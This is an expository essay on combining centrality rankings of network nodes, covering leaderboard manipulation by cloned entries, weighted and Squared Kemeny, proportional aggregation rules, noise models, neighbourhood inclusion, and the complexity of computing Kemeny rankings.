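Evidence from AI leaderboards suggests that these effects can be large. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models in each exam subject, ranked them by average position on accuracy, speed and output length, and then added one more model. This reversed the order of some existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, adding Llama-2 dropped Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude-3-Opus one place further behind GPT-3.5 on speed.

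Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured how many places models move, using over 100,000 votes from LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to combine the votes. This model gives each competitor a strength and assumes that the probability of winning depends on the difference in strength. If every pair meets equally often, it gives the same order as counting wins, which is Borda's method.

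For each of the 55 models, Fleisig and colleagues found the competitor whose duplication raised it most and added ten copies of that competitor, assuming each copy would get the same results as the original. One model rose from 19th place to 4th, but most gains were between one and seven places, and the average gain was 2.74 places. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move. Large networks often have many nodes with nearly equal scores, so their rankings may be vulnerable in the same way.

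Those figures are for a deliberate attack with well-chosen copies. To test whether ordinary entries also change the order, Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models and compared the order of those that remained. Including a family shifted other models by up to four places. Some of this was noise, because removing a family also removes its votes, and removing the same number of votes at random moved models too. But the boosts from including the ChatGPT, LLaMA and Command-R families were larger than random removal could explain.

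They also tried a defence based on Nauru's $1/p$ rule, giving more weight to wins by highly placed models. With ten copies, this cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, to 2.81.

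## How much say should each ranking have?

Copying a measure, unlike copying a node, gives that measure more say, just as a larger weight would.

If input ranking $j$ has weight $w_j$, the weighted Borda score of node $i$ is

$$S_w(i) = \sum_j w_j\bigl(\text{below}_j(i) - \text{above}_j(i)\bigr),$$

and a weighted Kemeny ranking is an ordering $\pi$ that minimizes

$$K_w(\pi) = \sum_j w_j\, d(r_j, \pi).$$

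Only the ratios between the weights matter, so we can scale them to add up to 1. Both formulas are sums over the inputs, so entering a ranking three times has the same effect as giving it a weight of 3.

### Counting betweenness more than once

Suppose an analyst enters the kite's degree and closeness rankings once each and its betweenness ranking $k$ times. With the Borda points from the earlier table, Fernando's score is $14 + 6k$ and Heather's is $1 + 9k$.

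| Copies of betweenness | Share of the weight | Fernando, Garth (each) | Heather | Diane | Ike | First under Borda | First under Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 20 | 10 | 14 | −11 | Fernando, Garth | Fernando, Garth |
| 2 | 50% | 26 | 19 | 15 | −8 | Fernando, Garth | Fernando, Garth, Heather |
| 3 | 60% | 32 | 28 | 16 | −5 | Fernando, Garth | Heather |
| 4 | 67% | 38 | 37 | 17 | −2 | Fernando, Garth | Heather |
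| 5 | 71% | 44 | 46 | 18 | 1 | Heather | Heather |

Under Kemeny, Heather leads outright once the betweenness ranking is counted three times, and counting it more often doesn't change the combined ranking. With three copies, betweenness supplies three of the five rankings, so it has a majority on every pair that it orders strictly. The other two measures can only break its ties, for example by putting Carol and Ed above Jane. If the combined ranking may contain ties, those two measures have no influence, and the Kemeny ranking is the betweenness ranking.

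Borda responds more gradually. Heather needs five copies to pass Fernando and Garth. Ike, who trails Diane on both degree and closeness, needs 14 to pass her, compared with three under Kemeny.

Choosing which measures to include amounts to choosing weights, even if every measure then gets an equal vote. There are hundreds of measures, many of them variants of older ones, so an analyst trying to be thorough could easily include betweenness and two close relatives. This would have nearly the same effect as counting the betweenness ranking three times.

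An input's stated weight can also be a poor guide to how much it matters. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) studies composite indicators, most of which are weighted sums of variables, and finds that a variable's weight hardly ever matches its actual importance in the result. In most of the cases it examines, the variables are correlated in ways that mean no nonnegative weights would give them the importance the developers had announced. Similarly, giving the three rankings of the kite equal weights produced a Kemeny ranking with ties that was identical to the closeness ranking.

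One remedy for duplicates is to make similar measures share weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) develops this idea for AI benchmarks that combine many tasks. The designer chooses a distance between tasks. The weighting function must then give every task some weight, give nearby tasks similar weights, and leave the weights of distant tasks almost unchanged when someone adds a near-copy of an existing task.

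Eigenvector centrality ranks the kite's nodes almost the same way as degree, and adding it changed the combined orderings. Giving the two measures half a vote each undoes those changes. Ike again ranks above Carol under Borda, scoring −11 to her −13.5, and Fernando and Garth again rank above Diane under Kemeny.

But Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance to the designer, and it isn't obvious what it should be for centrality measures. If we use the distance between the rankings themselves, two measures that agree because they are both right would lose weight along with two that agree because they count the same thing. (The next section looks at how to tell these apart.)

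### When 51 percent gets everything

After removing duplicates, we still have to decide how much influence a weight should give a ranking. Suppose someone using a hotel website wants to sort hotels 60 percent by price, 30 percent by reviews and 10 percent by location. Kemeny returns the price ranking, and the other two criteria have no effect. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, argue that this makes Kemeny unsuitable for such a website, and that a criterion with 51 percent of the weight should have 51 percent of the influence.

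Borda does better in many cases, but not when two rankings are exact opposites. Each node's score in one ranking is then the negative of its score in the other, so with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, its total is 0.02 times its score in the heavier ranking. The combined order is therefore identical to the heavier ranking.

Lederer and colleagues revive a second rule from Kemeny's 1959 article, which they call Squared Kemeny. It minimizes

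$$\sum_j w_j\, d(r_j, \pi)^2.$$

Borda also minimizes a sum of squares, but it squares how far each node moves. Squared Kemeny counts the pairs on which the combined ranking disagrees with an input, then squares that total. It therefore penalizes ten disagreements with one ranking more than five with each of two equally weighted rankings.

To see the effect, take two rankings that disagree on $D$ pairs, the first with weight $w$. A compromise that sides with the second ranking on $x$ of those pairs is at distance $x$ from the first and $D - x$ from the second. Its cost under each rule is

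$$\text{Kemeny: } wx + (1-w)(D-x), \qquad \text{Squared: } wx^2 + (1-w)(D-x)^2.$$

The Kemeny cost is a straight line in $x$, so unless $w$ is exactly one half, the minimum is at one end and the result matches the heavier ranking on every pair. The squared cost is smallest at $x = (1-w)D$. If the rankings disagree on 10 pairs and the weights are 70 and 30 percent, minimizing the squared cost gives a result that agrees with the first ranking on seven of those pairs and with the second on three.

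The kite's three measures give a small example with equal weights. We again count a tie in an input as half a point, and require a strict combined ranking. Kemeny can't decide between Diane and Heather:

| | Distance to degree | Distance to closeness | Distance to betweenness | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diane above Heather | 6.5 | 2 | 10.5 | 19 | 156.5 |
| Heather above Diane | 7.5 | 2 | 9.5 | 19 | 150.5 |

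Squared Kemeny puts Heather above Diane because betweenness is the measure furthest from the result. It keeps the rest of the Kemeny order, so Ike stays below Carol and Ed.

The rules differ more with three copies of betweenness. Betweenness contradicts both other measures on seven pairs: Heather against Fernando and Garth, and Ike against Diane, Andre, Beverly, Carol and Ed. Kemeny agrees with betweenness on all seven. Squared Kemeny agrees with it on four, which is close to betweenness's 60 percent share of the rankings. But Squared Kemeny allows any four that fit together in one ordering, so Heather can come first, second or third, and an analyst could not use the result to decide whether to protect her.

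### The theorem and the guarantees

Lederer and colleagues turn the result for two rankings into an axiom, 2-rankings-proportionality. This axiom requires a method to split the disputed pairs between two rankings in proportion to their weights, rounded to whole pairs. They prove that Squared Kemeny is the only method that satisfies it together with neutrality, reinforcement and continuity. Young and Levenglick's theorem about Kemeny also uses neutrality and reinforcement, so the main difference is that proportionality replaces the Condorcet condition.

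With more than two rankings, the guarantee is weaker. Let $M = N(N-1)/2$ be the number of pairs of nodes. If an input ranking $r$ has weight $\alpha$, every Squared Kemeny ranking $\pi$ satisfies

$$d(r, \pi) \leq \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\; M.$$

The proof compares $\pi$ with $r$. If $r$ were the combined ranking, the objective would be at most $(1-\alpha)M^2$, because $r$ is at distance 0 from itself and at most $M$ from any other ranking. The objective at $\pi$ is at least $\alpha\, d(r,\pi)^2$. Since $\pi$ minimizes the objective, $\alpha\, d(r,\pi)^2 \le (1-\alpha)M^2$.

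For ten nodes, a ranking with 80 percent of the weight can therefore disagree with the result on at most 22 of the 45 pairs. At 50 percent or less, the bound is at least $M$, so it doesn't limit the disagreement. A second bound covers groups of rankings and becomes informative above 25 percent when there are many nodes. Lederer and colleagues also computed the largest possible distance exactly for six items. It falls roughly linearly as the weight grows, but Squared Kemeny can still return the complete reverse of an input with about 17 percent of the weight. Under Kemeny, this can happen to any input with less than half the weight.

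They also used both rules to rank 25 cities, with 40 percent of the weight on income per person, 30 percent on air quality and 30 percent on hours of sunshine. Kemeny's top five were the five richest cities in order of income: San Francisco, New York, Zurich, Dublin and Sydney. Dublin is the least sunny of the 25, and Zurich is the third least sunny. Squared Kemeny's top five were San Francisco, New York, Sydney, Toronto and Dubai, with Zurich tenth and Dublin eleventh.

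Income dominated the Kemeny ranking even though it did not have a majority of the weight. Air quality and sunshine often disagree about which of two cities should rank higher, and when they do, their weights cancel and the order follows income. Dubai, for example, is first for sunshine and 23rd for air quality. Kemeny's answer is slightly less certain than the city example suggests, because four orderings tied for best and the researchers broke the tie by raising the weight on income a little.

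### Giving every ranking its share of pairs

*Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) sets a stricter standard. An input ranking with weight $w$ should agree with the combined ranking on at least $wM$ of the $M$ pairs of nodes, rounded down. Five nodes form ten pairs, so a ranking with 10 percent of the weight should agree on at least one.

Squared Kemeny can fail even this. If abcde has 10 percent of the weight, and aedcb, bedca and cdeba have 30 percent each, it returns edcba, which contradicts abcde on all ten pairs.

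The Proportional Sequential Borda rule avoids this by reducing a ranking's weight as the ranking gets its way. Each ranking starts with a budget equal to its weight times the number of pairs. The rule then fills the combined ranking from the top, and each round has three steps:

1. Using the current budgets as weights, find the node with the highest Borda score among those that remain. A node earns one point for each remaining node below it.
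2. Place that node in the next position. Its price is the number of nodes still to be placed, since it will rank above all of them.
3. Divide the price among the rankings in proportion to how much each contributed to the node's score, and deduct each share from that ranking's budget. If a share is larger than the budget, deduct only what is left.

Lederer's example has two rankings of five nodes, abcde with weight 0.6 and deacb with weight 0.4. Their budgets start at 6 and 4.

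| Round | Budgets | Node placed | Its score | Price | Deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 | a | 32 | 4 | 3 and 1 |
| 2 | 3 and 3 | d | 12 | 3 | 0.75 and 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 and 0.75 | b | 4.5 | 2 | 2 and 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 and 0.75 | e | 0.75 | 1 | 0 and 0.75 |

In the first round, a's score is $6 \times 4 + 4 \times 2 = 32$. The first ranking contributes three quarters of that score, so it covers three quarters of the price. The two rankings then have equal budgets, and the second ranking's top node, d, wins the next round. The final order is adbec, with c in last place.

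The result agrees with the first ranking on seven pairs and with the second on six, above their shares of six and four. Kemeny would return abcde, which agrees with the second ranking on only three pairs. Ordinary weighted Borda returns adbce, which agrees with the second ranking on five, so in this case that ranking gets its share even without the budgets. The budgets matter when the two rankings are closer to opposites.

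The rule always meets the standard for two reasons. Each deduction is at most the number of new pairs on which the ranking agrees with the result, and the budgets left at the end add up to at most 0.75. A ranking that started with a budget of 4 has therefore had at least 3.25 deducted, so it agrees with the result on at least four pairs, since the number of pairs is whole.

That argument covers each ranking separately, but several similar rankings can still lose out as a group, because the rule may deduct from them more than once for the same pair. Lederer illustrates this with bcade and cbade at 35 percent each, and adebc and adecb at 15 percent each. Suppose a wins its first-round tie with b and c. The two heavier rankings both place a above d and e but below b and c, so together they gain only two pairs, yet the rule deducts 1.08 from each of them, or 2.15 in total.

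The Flow-adjusting Borda rule places nodes in the same way but deducts points for each pair separately. Placing node a first creates four pairs: a above b, a above c, a above d and a above e. For each pair, the rule deducts a total of one point from rankings that agree with it. It finds suitable deductions by solving a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of the most that can be sent through a network whose links have limited capacities. In the example, it deducts one point from each of the four rankings. The final order is abcde, whereas the simpler rule gives abdce.

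With this change, the rule satisfies a stronger condition. For any group of rankings with total weight $\alpha$, at least $\lfloor \alpha M \rfloor$ pairs in the result match at least one ranking in the group. A single ranking can still agree with few of these pairs, since different rankings may match different pairs. For both of his rules, Lederer also proves that the rankings in such a group agree with the result on an average of at least $\alpha M/4 - 3/16$ pairs.

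### Which pairs does the minority get?

All these guarantees treat every pair of items alike, although the top of a ranking usually matters more than the bottom. Aziz, Lederer and Sharara illustrate the problem with six items in *Proportional Rank Aggregation with Generalized Kemeny Utilities*. The ranking 123456 has weight 0.6 and its reverse, 654321, has weight 0.4. Six items form 15 pairs, so a proportional result should agree with the first ranking on nine pairs and with the second on six.

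The combined ranking 126543 gives them exactly that, but it follows the minority's order only in the last four places. Someone who reads only the first two names would see just the majority's ranking.

This is a gap in the standard more than in Lederer's rule. On these two rankings, Proportional Sequential Borda returns 162534, which alternates between the two sides' favourites and puts the minority's first choice second. This order agrees with the majority on nine pairs and with the minority on six, but the standard alone doesn't ensure a result like this.

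Aziz and colleagues respond by giving more weight to pairs near the top. In their example, each agreement about the node in first place is worth 16 points, and agreements about the next four places are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1. An input that matches the result completely gets 129 points, so the majority is entitled to 77 and the minority to 51. The ranking 126543 gives the minority only 17. The ranking 342156 gives the majority 77 and the minority 52, so it passes.

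They also describe Proportional Sequential Eating, a rule that finds such rankings. At the start of each round, every remaining item has one unit of material. Each input ranking uses up its lowest remaining item, at a speed proportional to its budget, then the next lowest, and so on. The item that lasts longest takes the next place in the combined ranking, and the rule reduces the budgets before the next round. In the six-item example, the majority ranking uses up 6, 5 and 4 in the time that the minority ranking uses up 1 and 2, so 3 lasts longest and comes first.

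The weights can't be too steep. If first place is worth far more than all the later places together, no ranking can divide the points fairly, because only one item can be first. Aziz and colleagues work out the exact limit, which for six items lets the weights grow as fast as 1, 2, 6, 24 and 120 from fifth place up to first. Their rule always finds a fair ranking within this limit, but above it some profiles have none.

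I doubt that 342156 is what someone with the original complaint wanted. The minority's two favourites, 6 and 5, now come last, and the top places go to items that both sides consider mediocre. If these were nodes in a network, ranked once by reach and once by brokerage, a team that could protect two nodes would choose 1 and 6, the best on each measure, from 162534, but 3 and 4, the best compromises, from 342156. The better choice depends on whether excelling on one measure is enough to make a node worth protecting. Aziz and colleagues say it remains open which way of counting agreement to use in practice.

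Another option is to return more than one ranking. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to represent a large collection of rankings by a small one. It proves that the small collection can always preserve how often a node appears near the top. For example, if half of the input rankings put a node in their top ten, at least two of four output rankings will too. The small collection can't always preserve pairwise majorities in the same way. An analyst with three centrality measures can simply show all three, but the idea could help when hundreds of people have ranked their colleagues.

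### When the outlier is simply wrong

So far we have assumed that every ranking deserves its share. The case for majority rule is strongest when the inputs are attempts to measure the same thing. The Mallows model resembles the noise model described earlier for Borda, but it uses the Kendall distance. If the true order is $\pi$, an input $r$ has probability

$$P(r \mid \pi) \propto \varphi^{\,d(r,\pi)}, \qquad 0 < \varphi < 1.$$

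Each pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability by $\varphi$. For several independent copies, the probabilities multiply and the distances add, so the likelihood of $\pi$ is proportional to $\varphi^{K(\pi)}$. The most likely true order is therefore the Kemeny ranking, which has the smallest total distance.

Fairness to every input only adds error when the inputs differ because of a mistake. Suppose an analyst ranks ten nodes by the same measure in ten runs. Nine runs give the same order, but someone sorted the tenth file upside down. Kemeny returns the order from the nine runs. Squared Kemeny follows the bad file on about a tenth of the 45 disputed pairs, so it puts four or five in the wrong order. Lederer's standard would also require at least four wrong pairs.

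Lederer and colleagues accept that majority rule suits elections and the search for a true order. Their conference slides list as an open question whether Squared Kemeny can also be justified as a way to find a true order. The obvious candidate is a model in which a ranking's probability falls with its squared distance from the true order. Large errors would be extremely rare under this model, so a single outlying ranking would pull the estimate strongly towards itself. That seems a bad assumption for data that may contain a file with its ranking reversed.

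Noise is a less convincing explanation when the outliers agree with each other. With ten nodes and $\varphi = 0.9$, a complete reversal is about 115 times less likely than a perfect copy. If four of ten runs came back reversed, the sensible conclusion would be that those four measured something else, and combining all ten into one ranking would hide this.

Different centrality measures are mostly in that position, since they aren't noisy measurements of one thing. If the analyst cares about both reach and control, a proportional method makes more sense than one that lets the majority decide every pair, although the weights still have to come from somewhere. (A later section looks at learning them from data.)

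An analyst often has both kinds of input, for example after recalculating several measures on many slightly altered versions of a network. It then seems best to merge the repeated rankings for each measure first, using Kemeny aggregation, because an outlier among them is probably an error. A proportional method can then merge the results across measures.

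## Does agreement among measures show that the order is right?

Degree, closeness and betweenness all put Diane above Andre. Much of the appeal of combining centrality measures comes from the intuition that such agreement is evidence for the order, just as we usually believe a story more when three witnesses tell it than when one does. The statistical argument for this assumes that the nodes have one true order, that each input ranking is a noisy copy of that order, and that the errors in different rankings are independent.

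### From noisy copies to the Kemeny ranking

*When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) traces the argument to Condorcet, who imagined voters comparing candidates two at a time and getting each comparison right with the same probability $p > 1/2$. A voter whose answers form a cycle starts again.

This is the Mallows model described earlier. Each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by $\varphi = (1-p)/p$. The likelihood of a candidate true order is then proportional to $\varphi$ raised to its total distance from the input rankings, so the Kemeny ranking is the most likely one. Peyton Young made this argument in 1988, two centuries after Condorcet.

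The argument holds only if there is a single true order, the same $\varphi$ applies to every ranking and every pair, and the errors are independent. Without independence, the probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

Even when the premises hold, the most likely order may not start with the node most likely to be first. The earlier profile of three rankings xyz and two yzx is an example, if all six orders were equally likely beforehand. The Kemeny ranking is xyz, with a total distance of 4. The other order with x first, xzy, has a distance of 9, while the two with y first have distances of 5 and 6. The chance that x is first is therefore proportional to $\varphi^4 + \varphi^9$, and the chance that y is first to $\varphi^5 + \varphi^6$. With $\varphi = 0.9$, these chances are 37 percent for x and 40 percent for y. x is more likely than y to be first only when $p$ exceeds about 0.59. Borda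 also puts y first, and when the rankings are barely better than coin tosses, the Borda winner is in general the node most likely to be first.

### How many rankings are enough?

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that under the Mallows model, no method needs fewer rankings than Kemeny with random tie-breaking to recover the true order with a given reliability. The number of rankings required grows logarithmically with the number of nodes.

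Kemeny returns the true order whenever every majority is right. With $m$ rankings, the chance of a wrong or tied majority on a given pair is at most $e^{-m(2p-1)^2/2}$ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. There are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs of $N$ nodes, so the chance of any error is below $\frac{N^2}{2}e^{-m(2p-1)^2/2}$. If $p = 0.7$, 87 rankings are enough to recover the order of ten nodes with 95 percent probability, and 202 are enough for a thousand nodes.

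These numbers are cautious, but there is also a minimum number of rankings needed. Swapping two neighbours in the true order changes the probability of each input ranking by at most a factor of $\varphi$, so a few rankings aren't enough to distinguish the two orders. Caragiannis and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound for every method. With $p = 0.7$, the bound is seven rankings for ten nodes and twelve for a thousand. With only three rankings of ten nodes, $p$ would have to be at least about 0.85.

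On the order of $N^2\ln(N/\varepsilon)$ rankings are provably enough for Borda to recover the true order, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable chance of error, though Borda may need fewer. *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-$k$ rankings* (2020) treats Borda as a fast approximation to Kemeny that recovers the true order with high probability. Counting only first places requires a number of rankings that grows exponentially with the number of nodes, because nodes near the bottom of the true order almost never come first.

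Given enough rankings, Borda and Kemeny both recover the true order if rankings at a smaller Kendall distance from it are always more likely, even if the noise doesn't follow the Mallows formula exactly. But Caragiannis and colleagues note that the noise in some real settings is far from the Mallows model, and their theorems still assume independent rankings of one true order.

### Is there one true order?

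Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and Network Flow*, argues that each centrality measure rests on assumptions about how things move through the network. He classifies flows by the routes they can take and how they spread. A measure that counts shortest paths suits a parcel, which is in one place at a time and usually takes a short route. A rumour, by contrast, stays with the person who passes it on and may take any route.

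On the kite, a parcel from Andre to Jane has to go through Heather, while Diane can pass a rumour directly to six people. Until we say what is moving through the network, it makes little sense to ask whether Heather or Diane is more important, and a method that estimates the answer from several measures is estimating something undefined.

Choosing a process can define a true order. For example, nodes can be ranked by the average size of the epidemic that starts at each one, with a fixed infection rate. But that order may not suit a closely related task. Bi, Jiao and Zhou (2025), in *Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks*, ranked 16 measures by how well they matched the influence of single nodes in a simulated epidemic, and again by how well their top 50 nodes spread it together. The two rankings of the measures had a correlation of −0.42.

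### Are the measures noisy copies?

If we define importance as control over traffic between other people, degree is hard to treat as a copy of the true order with random error added, because it ranks Heather below Andre every time we calculate it.

With enough noisy judges, the errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but a measure of something other than importance errs in the same direction every time. If most of the available measures favour nodes in dense clusters, adding more of them makes the majority larger without making it more correct. Three independent judges who are each right with probability $p$ produce a correct majority with probability $p^2(3-2p)$, which is 78 percent for $p = 0.7$ but only 35 percent for $p = 0.4$.

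The noise model also implies that nodes further apart in the true order get confused less often. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* gives a related condition under which Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all return the same order. If a majority puts $a$ above $b$ and a majority puts $b$ above $c$, the majority for $a$ over $c$ must be at least as large as the larger of those two. The kite's measures violate this condition. All three put Andre above Carol, and two put Carol above Ike, but only two put Andre above Ike. Three rankings are too few to reject a noise model statistically, but we know this violation isn't due to chance, because betweenness ranks Ike highly for being Jane's only connection.

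### Are the errors independent?

All the measures are calculated from the same list of links. If a survey misses the friendship between Heather and Ike, every measure will be wrong about the tail.

Suppose each of three measures has a 70 percent chance of ordering a given pair of nodes correctly, and all three agree. If their errors are independent and neither order was more likely beforehand, the odds that they are right are $(0.7/0.3)^3$ to 1, a probability of about 93 percent. If two of the measures reproduce the first, the probability is still 70 percent. Real measures fall somewhere in between, and we can't tell where from their agreement alone.

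For some pairs, we can show that the agreement was inevitable.

### Agreement that follows from the definitions

Andre has links to Beverly, Carol, Diane and Fernando. Diane has links to the other three, and of course needs no link to herself. This is enough to guarantee that Andre can't beat her on any of the kite's three measures:

- On degree, Diane matches each of Andre's links to a third person, and their own link counts once for each of them.
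- On closeness, any route from Andre to a third person starts with a step to one of his neighbours. Diane either is that neighbour or can reach them in one step, so she is never further away than he is.
- On betweenness, we can replace Andre with Diane in any shortest path that passes through him, and the new path is just as short. Diane can't already be on the path, because her links would then provide a shortcut past Andre.

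Schoch and Brandes (2016), in *Re-conceptualizing centrality in social networks*, show that the standard measures share a mathematical framework that implies the same result for all of them. If $N(j)$ is the set of $j$'s neighbours and $c$ is such a measure,

$$N(j) \subseteq N(i) \cup \{i\} \;\Rightarrow\; c(j) \leq c(i).$$

This condition is called neighbourhood inclusion. *Neighborhood-inclusion in networks*, a guide to netrankr, a software package for comparing nodes in this way, lists closeness, betweenness, eigenvector centrality and their variants among the measures the condition covers. One exception is an example in *Laplacian Eigenvector Centrality* (2025), where the measure of that name scores one node slightly higher than another whose neighbourhood includes the first node's.

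Brandes and colleagues go further and make the condition part of the definition of a centrality measure, along with the requirement that symmetric nodes get equal scores. Under that definition, a measure that put Andre above Diane wouldn't count as a centrality measure, so the fact that every centrality measure puts Diane at least level with him is not evidence about her influence.

On the kite, neighbourhood inclusion settles ten of the 45 pairs. Symmetry raises this to 14. For example, Carol can't outrank Andre, and Beverly must tie with Andre, so Carol can't outrank Beverly either. Degree, closeness and betweenness strictly agree on 26 pairs, so more than half of these agreements were predictable from the definitions.

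Much of the remaining agreement is also automatic. *Centrality Measures in Networks* (2016) compares nodes by how many others they can reach within one step, two steps, and so on. If one node reaches at least as many as another at every distance, it can't have lower degree or closeness. For example, Fernando reaches 5, 8 and 9 people within one, two and three steps, while Andre reaches 4, 7 and 8. On the kite, this comparison gives a strict order for 30 pairs, the same 30 on which at least one measure ranks one person higher and none ranks the other higher. For 16 of these pairs, neighbourhood inclusion and symmetry don't determine the order, so it is informative that betweenness never reverses it. Degree and closeness, however, could not have contradicted each other even on these 16.

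On some networks, the standard measures cannot disagree. netrankr's *Uniquely ranked graphs* describes threshold graphs, in which neighbourhood inclusion determines how every pair of nodes is ranked. A simple example is a star, which has a hub linked to every other node and no other links. All standard measures give the same ranking of a star, whether or not the hub has any influence over the other nodes.

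### How strongly do measures agree in practice?

Bi and colleagues compared their 16 measures on 80 real networks of roughly 100 to 6,300 nodes, including animal contacts, power grids and retweets. At least three of the networks seem to appear twice under different names. For each pair of measures, they calculated Kendall's tau, which is the share of node pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order. They then averaged tau over the networks.

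All 120 correlations were positive, with an average of about 0.55. If there were no ties, two typical measures would agree on about 78 percent of node pairs. The lowest correlation was 0.15, between eccentricity, which depends on the distance to the furthest node, and leverage centrality, which compares a node's degree with its neighbours' degrees. The highest was 0.97, between eigenvector centrality and subgraph centrality, which counts the walks that start and end at a node.

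Seven measures, including degree and the k-shell number, had correlations above 0.7 with one another. Another four, including closeness and eigenvector centrality, had correlations above 0.8. The remaining five, including betweenness, correlated weakly with most measures and with each other.

If an analyst gave all 16 measures an equal vote, 11 of the votes would therefore come from two groups of similar measures. This is a form of the duplication problem from the previous section. A large majority could come mostly from one group.

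The weak correlations may also be misleading. Bi and colleagues keep tied pairs in the denominator of tau, which lowers it for measures that give many nodes the same score. On the kite, the k-shell ranking would have a correlation of only 0.51 with itself, because it ties 22 of the 45 pairs. Eccentricity also produces many ties, which may explain some of its apparent disagreement with other measures.

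A single correlation also doesn't show where in the ranking the measures agree. According to *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014), two measures can have almost the same top nodes but a low tau, because they order the many unimportant nodes differently. In the kite, by contrast, all three measures put Jane last or joint last, but no two put the same person alone in first place.

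### Reporting only the order that must hold

If much of the agreement among measures follows from their definitions, and the disagreement reflects different ideas of importance, an analyst could produce a partial order instead of a full ranking. This partial order would include only the comparisons that must hold under every standard measure and leave the other pairs undecided.

But neighbourhood inclusion may settle very little of the order. On the kite, it rules out first place for only five people, and Ike is among the five who could still come first. *Network Centrality in R*, an R-bloggers post on the netrankr package, warns that the condition probably settles few pairs in large real networks.

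Probabilities can help compare nodes that the partial order leaves unordered. Shvydun describes expected rank, which is a node's average position across all strict orderings compatible with the partial order. Another option is to calculate the share of these orderings that put one node above another. Listing all the orderings quickly becomes impractical as networks grow, so Schoch and Brandes suggest sampling them.

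The kite is small enough for an exact count. Of its 3,628,800 strict orderings, 31,680 respect neighbourhood inclusion. Diane comes first in 42 percent of them, and her average position is 2.0. Heather and Ike follow at 4.1 each, ahead of Fernando and Garth at 4.3. But these orderings all separate Fernando from Garth, which no measure based only on the links can do. If we tie the symmetric pairs instead, only 210 orderings remain. If we also require the order to respect how many people each person reaches within each distance, there are just 24. (Betweenness doesn't have to respect these numbers in general, but on the kite it does.)

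| Share of orderings with | Neighbourhood inclusion | Symmetric pairs tied | Numbers within each distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane above Fernando | 76% | 67% | 46% |
| Diane above Heather | 73% | 63% | 54% |
| Ike above Carol | 90% | 91% | 67% |
| Heather above Ike | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Jane above Carol | 54% | 57% | 0% |

I would not read these shares as the chance that one person is more important than another. They are calculated as if every permitted ordering were equally likely, and there is no reason to think that the true order or the available measures are spread so evenly. Jane has one link and is the furthest from everyone else, yet she ranks above Carol in 54 percent of the orderings in the first column, because neighbourhood inclusion places three people above Carol and only two above Jane. Diane's lead over Fernando also disappears when we add a reasonable condition.

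It seems more useful to report the settled pairs, then list which measures rank each node higher in the remaining pairs. On the kite, comparing the numbers of people within each distance leaves 12 pairs undecided, and degree and betweenness disagree on all of them. Someone who knows whether direct contact (degree) or control over traffic (betweenness) matters more can settle all 12 by choosing the corresponding measure.

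## How hard is it to compute the Kemeny ranking of a large network?

Finding the kite's Kemeny ranking required no search because its majorities form no cycle. In general, computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as $N^2$ or $N^3$. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for tens of thousands of other problems, including finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) calls the question of whether such methods exist the biggest open problem in mathematics.

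### From two rankings to three

If there are only two strict rankings, each is already a Kemeny ranking, so no search is needed. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard if the number of rankings can grow without limit. Their proof left open the usual case in network analysis, where a handful of measures rank very many nodes.

Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with only four input rankings. They start from the feedback arc set problem, described earlier, and put an extra node in the middle of each arrow, splitting it into two half-arrows. Two of the four rankings place every original node above the midpoints of its outgoing arrows, and the other two place it below the midpoints of its incoming arrows. Within each pair of rankings, any other two nodes appear in opposite orders, so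 those preferences cancel. The margins therefore reproduce the graph, with 2 on each half-arrow and 0 everywhere else, and a Kemeny ranking solves the feedback arc set problem.

Adding a ranking and its exact reverse to the input leaves every pairwise margin unchanged, so hardness for four rankings implies hardness for every larger even number.

Hardness is more difficult to prove for an odd number of rankings. Every pair of nodes then has a majority, so the graph has an arrow between every two nodes, and we can't simply leave out arrows that the proof doesn't need. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues proved hardness for seven rankings in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2019). The cases of three and five rankings remained open until July 2026.

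| Number of strict rankings | Difficulty | Settled by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | easy | – |
| 4, 6, 8, … | NP-hard | Dwork and colleagues, 2001 |
| 7, 9, 11, … | NP-hard | Bachmeier and colleagues, 2019 |
| 3 and 5 | NP-hard | Peters and Madarasi, separately, 2026 |

Peters had been asking language models about the case of five rankings for some time, with little success. He then gave two earlier papers to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model in a mode that encourages it to use many subagents, and warned it against the approach that previous models had kept trying. It found a proof for five rankings after working on its own for about six hours and 45 minutes. The proof was complicated, so Peters had GPT and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 simplify it over many rounds. Claude made little progress on three rankings but left notes and scripts. GPT used these and the proof for five to find a proof for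 three in roughly four hours.

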